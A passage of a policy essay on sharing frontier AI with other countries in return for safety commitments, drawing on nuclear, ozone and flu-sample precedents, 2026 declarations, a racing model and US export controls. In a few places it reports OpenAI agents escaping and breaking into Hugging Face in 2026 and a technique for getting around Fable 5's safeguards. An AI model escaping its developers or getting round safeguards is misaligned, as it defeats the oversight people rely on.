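The first two conditions fit into a short formula. Let A be the yearly value of the access to the recipient, S the value of the best substitute it could get elsewhere, and C the yearly cost of obeying the limits. Let p be the chance that the giver discovers a breach and cuts off access. A government that cares only about these sums will comply if

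p × (A − S) > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth $100 million to a government, compliance costs it $30 million, and cheating carries a 50% chance of being caught and losing access. With no substitute, cheating saves $30 million but carries an expected loss of $50 million, so the government complies. If another supplier offers a system worth $60 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the government is better off cheating. Perfect inspection would raise the expected loss to $40 million, so the government would comply again. But if the substitute were worth $80 million, the government would lose only $20 million even under perfect inspection, so it would still cheat.

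The formula leaves out whether a country's compliance matters to other countries. A country with no prospect of building a dangerous model gives up almost nothing by promising not to build one. Such promises are easy to obtain but do little to reduce the risk.

### Nuclear energy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model for such a bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help one another obtain it. This help could bring the recipient closer to a bomb, since an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

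Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States with more of these agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received technical aid on the fuel cycle, the processes for making and recycling reactor fuel, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects nuclear technology.

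Both findings are correlations. A government already considering a bomb has extra reason to ask for such help, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated Fuhrmann's article in the journal that published it.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested the related claim that building power reactors leads to building bombs. Miller counted 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some time between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor joined a grid. Ten of these had an energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five had started one before they began pursuing weapons, and only Argentina had a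 reactor running by then. In a statistical comparison, states with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to succeed if they tried.

Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right. Miller's comparison has so few cases that it could easily miss a modest effect. It also measures something different from Fuhrmann's, because a state can sign a cooperation agreement and train physicists without ever starting a reactor.

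Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. A state that buys reactors abroad gives intelligence agencies purchases to track and sites to watch, and it usually has to accept inspections. Israel, North Korea and Syria all tried to avoid this attention by working in secret without a public energy programme. A state with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members have since 1992 made exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, including any bought elsewhere.

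On this account, peaceful assistance restrained its recipients because they needed regular supplies and the suppliers monitored them; gratitude mattered little. None of these studies shows that Article IV persuaded states to give up the bomb in the first place. Many members had never wanted nuclear weapons, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and built them.

Hosted access to AI resembles reactor fuel, since the recipient needs it continuously and the provider can see some of what the recipient does with it. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer. AI suppliers are also less united than nuclear suppliers. Miller cites research suggesting that competition between nuclear suppliers can lower their export standards, and the United States and China have no common rules for AI exports comparable to those of the Nuclear Suppliers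 Group. A government that dislikes American conditions can ask a Chinese company instead, or download Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the formula, S is already high and probably rising.

### The ozone layer

The best precedent for the bargain is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India did not join at first. They used very little of these chemicals, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon want refrigerators, and CFCs from those could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. Both governments wanted money and technology to switch to substitutes.

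At a meeting in London in 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They gave it $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits and half the seats on the fund's executive committee. The amended treaty acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology.

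All three conditions held. China and India valued the help, richer countries could have refused it, and the absence of two such large countries would have harmed the ozone layer. Besides offering the fund, the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the fund rather than the trade restrictions.

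Membership did not guarantee compliance either. Emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, rose after 2012, although production should have ended everywhere by 2010. Atmospheric scientists traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after they published their findings. They could trace the emissions because CFCs stay in the air, where instruments can measure them. Satellites may detect a giant data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a model that breaks the rules.

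AI differs in two other ways that make the ozone bargain harder to copy. Countries that gave up CFCs could keep their refrigerators, because chemical companies developed substitutes. A state that gives up the most capable AI may have no safe substitute that offers the same military or commercial advantage. The countries that produced the most CFCs had also accepted limits themselves before they paid others to do so. If the United States offered Brazil money today to accept limits on frontier AI, Brazil could reasonably ask which limits the United States had accepted.

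### Flu samples

In the influenza case, Indonesia, a developing country, withheld virus samples that everyone else needed. The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on governments to send it samples of new flu viruses, which laboratories use to track mutations and companies use to make vaccines. By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The Indonesian government stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. It objected that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines.

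After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under it, governments are expected to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts with the WHO. A company might promise to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, or to reserve that share at affordable prices. Manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network also pay half of its running costs. The contracts bind the companies that sign them, although the framework itself is not a treaty.

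The case shows that a government that feels cheated may withhold cooperation even when this endangers its own people. It also shows that poorer countries can win enforceable promises from companies without waiting for a treaty. The vaccine promises are harder to judge because companies only have to keep them in a pandemic, when governments of countries with vaccine factories will want the first doses for their own citizens.

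Indonesia had leverage because nobody else could supply its strains. Few countries have anything so irreplaceable to withhold from an AI company. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a South Centre paper, Danish (2026) argues that AI companies extract value from developing countries' data and asks the UN panel to work out how much. But if Senegal stopped its data from leaving the country, AI models might get worse at Wolof and would otherwise hardly change.

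Reports of AI incidents are a closer match to flu samples. If an escaped agent broke into a ministry's network in Dakar and the ministry told nobody, other governments would lose a warning. Treating governments fairly is a good way to keep them willing to report, but that probably doesn't justify giving them frontier models. Helping them handle the next incident would be a more natural return for their reports.

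### Using AI as the reward

Strategic benefit sharing would apply the bargain to frontier AI. The US government might give allies monitored access to its best unreleased models if they took steps at home to keep weapons-capable AI from spreading. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI domestically, keep dangerous capabilities from others, and receive benefits to make up for the cost of regulation.

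The United States could also make a deal with a rival, sharing narrow models useful mainly for defence if the rival agreed to stop especially risky development and not to steal American model weights. The deal would protect the American lead, and supporters hope that lead would leave time for safety work.

The giver could share a model one to three generations old, limit the model's speed, or filter its answers. It could also share influence, for instance by letting other governments add tests that American models have to pass. A small state that complains of having no say might value that influence more than a faster model, and sharing it would carry little risk of misuse.

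The recipient also has to believe that good behaviour will be rewarded. When the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, those users had broken no promise. Let q be the chance that a government loses access even though it complies, and p the chance that it loses access if it cheats. It will now comply only if

(p − q) × (A − S) > C.

In the earlier example with no substitute, p was 50% and the government had $50 million to lose by cheating. If it has a 25% chance of losing access even if it complies, cheating costs it only $25 million, which is less than the $30 million it saves. An unreliable supplier therefore gives the government less reason to comply, however good its model is.

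Governments could build trust by starting with small steps that either side can reverse, by letting inspectors check both sides, or by leaving something valuable with a third party, which a government would lose if it broke the agreement. These methods may fail if AI gives one state an overwhelming advantage. That state could then break its word without consequences, and a rival that foresaw this might refuse a deal that would make both safer.

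### Countries that build no frontier models

Few governments could build a frontier model, but the support of others may still matter. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that people working on catastrophic risk have underestimated developing countries. Some, such as India, Singapore and Brazil, could affect whether anyone builds dangerously misaligned AI. They might host the supercomputers or data centres that train it, their developers might modify a powerful open model and make it more dangerous, and their workers might supply the human ratings that developers use to train models.

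A government could regulate each of these activities. Abungu and colleagues suggest that developers who adapt the most advanced open models should assess the risks, report serious problems to a public agency, and get its approval before releasing a model if the risk is severe or very uncertain. They concede that such rules need efficient, well-funded agencies, which most developing countries lack. They think India and Singapore could run them, since both already do so for goals they consider important enough.

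The point about data centres has become more persuasive since 2023. Stargate UAE is planned for Abu Dhabi, so an agreement that allowed inspectors only into American data centres would leave out a major site. It is therefore worth sharing AI with the Emirates in return for their compliance. The point about human ratings is weaker, because a developer that lost its workers in one country could hire in another. Neither point applies to Malawi, because it would not train frontier models even without an agreement.

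Abungu and colleagues also argue from history that countries without a leading technology can still shape the rules for it. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, India led developing countries in insisting that rich ones bear more of the burden. The agreement says that developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies, and only encourages the others to move in that direction. In 2001, while AIDS was devastating southern Africa, African governments and their allies persuaded the World Trade Organization to confirm that a government could license the manufacture of a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Two years later, the organization let countries without drug factories import medicines made under such licenses.

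Developing countries had real influence in both cases, but they used it to loosen their own obligations, for understandable reasons. Exempting poor countries is tolerable in a climate treaty, because each country's emissions add a little to the total. But a single exempt country with a large data centre might be enough to defeat the purpose of a treaty against engineered pathogens or runaway AI.

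Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that developing countries may press for weaker international rules, and relax their own to attract developers, if they come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to their growth. The Group of 77's emphasis on development could encourage this, although the crop advice and eye screening that its members need do not require the most dangerous models. Abungu and colleagues want other governments to include developing countries in negotiations from the beginning, because countries that have to fight for a place will distrust any resulting agreement. They also suggest conferences to train officials about the risks. Both measures would cost much less than sharing frontier AI and would not give anyone a dangerous capability.

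### What governments supported in 2026

Four events in 2026 give some evidence of how much support common rules have.

On 12 February the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, as Danish reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China voted in favour. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The result shows wide support for a shared source of evidence, but the panel cannot regulate anyone, so voting for it commits a government to little.

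The harder argument was over who would control the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating its experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed anything that might let governments influence the findings. Oweke thinks such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that giving governments too large a role can damage its credibility. Giving more countries a say may therefore increase their trust in the panel at the expense of its scientific credibility.

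A week after the vote, governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing the resulting New Delhi Declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed it. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an Emirati editorial, called it "a decisive step" towards AI that works for everyone. That description is generous, because the declaration doesn't commit any government to share anything in particular or to stop doing anything. In it, governments "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter for spreading AI resources and recognise the importance of security measures that industry adopts voluntarily.

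The leaders of Finland and Norway were more specific on 21 September in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission put their names to it. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne later said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call.

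On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a declaration signed by companies as well as states. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agree to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

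| Event | Support | United States | China | Is access conditional on obligations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the UN panel, February | 117 countries | Against | In favour | No, the vote concerned the panel's members |
| New Delhi Declaration, February | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Endorsed | Endorsed | No, wider access is a voluntary aim |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Absent | Absent | No, leaders ask for both access and controls |
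| Paris Declaration, November | 9 countries and 9 companies | Absent | Absent | No, signatories want AI "widely available to all" |

None of the four shows whether the bargain works, because nobody offered access in return for compliance. But they suggest that some developing countries will support limits without such an offer. Kenya and South Africa joined the Finnish–Norwegian call, and Sierra Leone signed in Paris. These countries may still expect something in return, since the call asked governments to give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. However, they were promised help with safety rather than frontier models.

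The least demanding declaration drew the widest support. Both superpowers endorsed the New Delhi text, but neither joined the two that contained specific controls. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and a government may stay away because it dislikes the host or the forum. The United States does sign AI agreements that suit it. In November it signed one with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains, with five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. But the record gives no sign that broad support among other countries has yet led either superpower to accept limits on its own frontier models.

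### What might move the builders

The companies are a somewhat better case. OpenAI promised to be able to shut down models during training and internal use, which covers the kind of work its agents were doing when they escaped in July 2026. If OpenAI keeps the promise, the Paris meeting may have made a similar escape less likely. The declaration is weaker on outside testing, which developers agree to support "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could meet that commitment without changing what it already does. The signatories also place developers under the oversight of their national authorities, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are in the United States, a country that did not sign.

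Sharing AI more widely would do little to fix this. Under the bargain, the recipients agree to restraint, but the greatest risks at the frontier come from those providing the AI. If Ghana endorses a treaty in return for cheap access to an American company's model, that does not make the company more careful. The case for the bargain is good where a recipient hosts frontier hardware, makes essential parts for it, or could become a refuge for a developer fleeing regulation. Elsewhere, governments should probably judge an AI programme by how much it benefits its users, and treat any goodwill at the United Nations as a bonus.

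Countries that want to change how AI companies behave have more to gain from reversing the bargain, so that they grant companies access to their customers, electricity and data-centre sites only if the companies accept the limits. Macron's proposal at Bridgetown to make market access depend on the Paris principles is an example. Barbados could not do this alone, because Google would lose little without its Barbadian customers. But at least 24 countries, including Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Canada, supported the Finnish–Norwegian call, the Paris Declaration or both. If they all refused to buy from developers that rejected independent testing, even companies that stayed away from Paris would have a strong reason to accept testing.

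These buyers would face the same test as any other giver. They would have to be willing to go without the best models for a while, and a company that doubted they would do so could wait for them to give in. They would also have to make market access depend on how a company runs its own laboratories, because a rule that covered only products on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

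## Whether exclusion drives countries to race

Some supporters of sharing fear that a country shut out of advanced AI will hurry to build its own and neglect safety. This would raise global risk only if exclusion makes governments want their own advanced AI and they can build it fast enough to matter.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI, which is extremely powerful. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

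A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins with an AI that works, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, whoever built it. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by skimping on safety when µ is large.

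Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until s = 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its safety level alone (a Nash equilibrium). Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

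When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the general formula is

chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(e × n),

or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ = 1, it gives these results:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Doubling the number of teams exactly cancels the benefit of halving their enmity. Adding a third team lowers the risk only if enmity falls by more than a third. Adding an eleventh lowers it only if enmity falls by more than about 9%.

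More information usually makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two original teams learns its own capability, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that finds itself weak has more reason to cut corners. The chance is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it will take risks to stay ahead. At a lower enmity of e = 0.5, however, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both.

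Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

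### What sharing does to the race

The racing model can support either side of the argument about sharing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity, which would make a disaster less likely. But if the shared technology lets another country compete, it adds a team to the race. Teams that work together may also learn more about what the others can do, which usually increases the danger unless they use their better relations to agree on safety.

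Giving a country access to AI affects the race differently from helping it build AI. A government with dependable hosted access to a foreign model does not become a new team, so the number of teams (n) stays the same. If that access reduces a potential competitor's hostility (e), the race becomes safer. Help with training frontier models might also reduce hostility, but it could create another competitor. If the country could never compete, neither effect matters much to the race.

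A newcomer may also be too far behind to affect anyone. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, capped at 1. If the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. A newcomer with a capability of 0.2 doesn't change that, but one with a capability of 0.7 becomes the runner-up and lowers the leader's safety level to 0.1.

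Under the same formula, export controls that hold back the runner-up should widen the leader's lead and let it be more careful. But if the controls doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.2. And if the runner-up is another American company, as it often is now, export controls don't widen the lead.

The racing model assumes that there is a single winner and that every team is equally hostile to every other. It also draws all teams' capabilities from the same range, so a small country would have as good a chance as the United States. Because of these simplifications, its percentages are not reliable estimates of the real chance of a disaster, but its account of how the pressures combine is still useful.

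### The nuclear debate

Political scientists had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz argued in a 1981 essay that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more stable, because a government that risks nuclear retaliation has a very strong reason not to start a war. In their joint 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Scott Sagan objected that Waltz treated each state as one careful person. Sagan argued that armed forces follow routines, hide mistakes and sometimes favour attacking first, so each new arsenal brings another chance of an accident or an unauthorised launch.

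Waltz's argument is hard to apply to AI. Every government knows roughly what a nuclear explosion would do to its capital, but it may badly misjudge what a rival's AI can do, and the threat of retaliation would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its developers. Sagan's argument applies more easily, because he worried about organisational failures like the one in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. However, Waltz and Sagan mainly discussed states that already had nuclear weapons, whereas the racing model is about the rush to develop a technology first.

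### The order of 12 June 2026

A recent US order was a test of how governments react to exclusion. The Commerce Department issued it under national security export controls (Kahn, 2026), and it led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for eighteen days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees but did not affect its other models.

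The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the company, the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic objected that this did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

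American organisations got access back first. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes the terms on which the Commerce Department lifted its controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department could still reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed, even if Anthropic met its commitments. Foreign customers therefore had no assurance that they would not lose access again.

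Other governments mostly responded by asking for cooperation and promising to depend less on American companies. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to "just accept this" and fail to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*).

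People in India have debated whether to spend $5 billion a year on Indian AI or to make more use of open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). Using open-source models would protect India against another cut-off without adding a competitor at the frontier.

### What governments want from sovereign AI

These governments want sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, computers and data their own country controls. Most of their stated reasons concern the risk of being cut off. When the European Commission announced a package of technology laws and investment in June 2026, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not depend on others for technologies that keep "our hospitals running, our energy grids stable and our services secure". *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*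 (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a former French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

Some politicians did talk about AI as a contest. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the most capable models, used in drones and cyber security, now determined "who wins and who loses in warfare". Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. People who warn about exclusion fear this reaction. But Tugendhat was no longer in government, and Nolan was writing four days after the order, too early to see whether any country would loosen its rules.

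The order is also hard to blame for Europe's plans, because the Commission released its package on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. European governments already had other grievances, including unexpected American tariffs and President Trump's demand for Greenland. The European Parliament had replaced Google with a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft's systems. The June order probably strengthened a wish for independence that several governments already had. Reliable access might weaken that wish, but it would have to be very reliable, and the order has given European governments a reason to doubt that it would be.

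China has been excluded for much longer. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though with some reversals. But China's State Council had already published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so the controls cannot have created that ambition.

American export controls may have changed what China spends its money on. In 2024 the Chinese government set up its third investment fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two funds together. Chinese companies can also still use American chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI in the short run, while giving China more reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot restrict.

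### Who could enter a race

Europe's plans are on the right scale on paper. Its package aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, close to the $500 billion that Stargate's backers planned to spend on American data centres. But the European money would also have to cover chips, cloud services and open-source software, and the Commission had not confirmed where it would come from. One of the proposed laws aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or between 2031 and 2033 at the earliest. Nolan reports that the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" because the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European technology.

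India's proposed fund would be smaller, at $5 billion a year. That could pay for five training runs a year at the $1 billion each that forecasters expected for 2027, but one data centre at Stargate's average price would take five years of funding. India has excellent engineers, but many of its AI researchers move abroad.

Even China has much less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a leading Chinese site, at Horinger, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. China has many other sites, so this one is a poor measure of the whole country. Chinese developers have also done more with their chips than that figure might suggest, since the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model released only 64 days earlier. They have stayed in the race despite a shortage of computing power, but this doesn't show that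 a country with far less could join.

The United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing power. All other countries combined have about two-thirds as much as China. They could buy more, but mostly from the same few suppliers, and an American export order could stop those suppliers from selling to them.

Most countries that complain of exclusion, including nearly all those that receive AI aid, could not enter the race. Denying Malawi access to a hosted model, for example, may be unfair, but it won't lead Malawi to train a dangerous rival. China was already racing before the United States restricted its chips, and the European Union might become a serious competitor if its members jointly funded one large project. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates might each contribute substantially to a coalition, and one or two of them might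 come close to the frontier alone if they spent enough.

A coalition would add fewer competitors than separate national projects. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In the racing model, that would add one team instead of five, and Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, would rather Europe didn't try to match the Americans at all. She doubts that closing the gap is worth the cost if the best European models are only a few percentage points worse, and she thinks talk of a race mainly helps the companies that sell AI. Smaller, more efficient models would protect European hospitals from a cut-off just as well.

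Exclusion is therefore most likely to drive a few rich or very large countries to race. Those countries would gain most from commitments about trade and access, and more aid for poorer countries would do little to reassure them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has changed its policy several times on who can have American chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some advanced models. Close allies could buy almost freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most of the rest faced limits.

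According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. This selective sharing covered even the large clusters of chips needed to train the best models. Many friendly governments also learned from the rule that Washington did not regard them as close allies.

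On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that industry and American allies had protested. The announcement did not formally cancel the rule, so companies had to decide for themselves how much of it to follow, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, an article on a technology trade site, traces the June 2026 order to the rule's category for model weights, although Anthropic mentions only "national security authorities".

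A replacement took a year and a half. In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews licence applications for advanced chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It sent a broader rule to the White House for review on 26 February but withdrew it two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. On 19 November, a new rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights.

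The November rule deals mainly with China. Chinese companies could not legally import the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing controls this way. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. Frontier training uses far more than that, so the rule will also affect many ordinary cloud businesses.

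The November rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick had decided that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass chips on to others. But Morrison Foerster notes that sales to buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports them. An Indonesian company may therefore need a licence to buy chips that an American company could install in Jakarta without one.

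That exception makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, because American officials can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. It also makes Indonesians more likely to depend on data centres subject to the American government's authority. If dependence makes governments want sovereign AI, the rule may give five countries more reason to want it. Few of them could train a frontier model soon, so they are more likely to respond by buying more from Chinese suppliers.

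### The race to supply everyone else

The United States and China are also competing to sell AI to other countries. William Kimmitt, an American trade official, said the American AI Exports Program should help ensure that the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure runs on "American technology, standards, and values" (International Trade Administration). Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications to the program by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The packages the government selects may get help from American diplomats and faster attention to their export licences (Pillsbury).

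The United States is also building an alliance called Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips and counter Chinese AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. China has its new cooperation organisation and a steady supply of good open-weight models, which are probably more important for most users.

This rivalry could make AI less safe if each side dropped its conditions for fear of losing customers to the other. Two cases give that worry some support. The AI Diffusion Rule offered chips in exchange for safety and security measures, and the US government abandoned it after buyers and sellers complained. Research on nuclear exports suggests that competition between suppliers may have lowered standards.

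Other evidence points in the opposite direction, since suppliers have sometimes withheld what buyers want. In June and November 2026 the US government restricted sales even though it knew that foreign customers might turn to China. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and accepted a lower score on its own test of attacks. But the American restrictions mostly limited who could use the technology, and a buyer with a valid licence can still use its chips to train an unsafe model.

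Competition for customers is probably less dangerous than the race to build the most powerful AI. A company that loses a contract in Kenya can win one in Ghana, so it has less reason to take big risks to be first. Competition between suppliers can also improve safety if customers ask for safer systems. A government that can choose between an American and a Chinese system could refuse both until one came with independent test results and an off switch. It would need a few staff who could judge whether the tests were any good.
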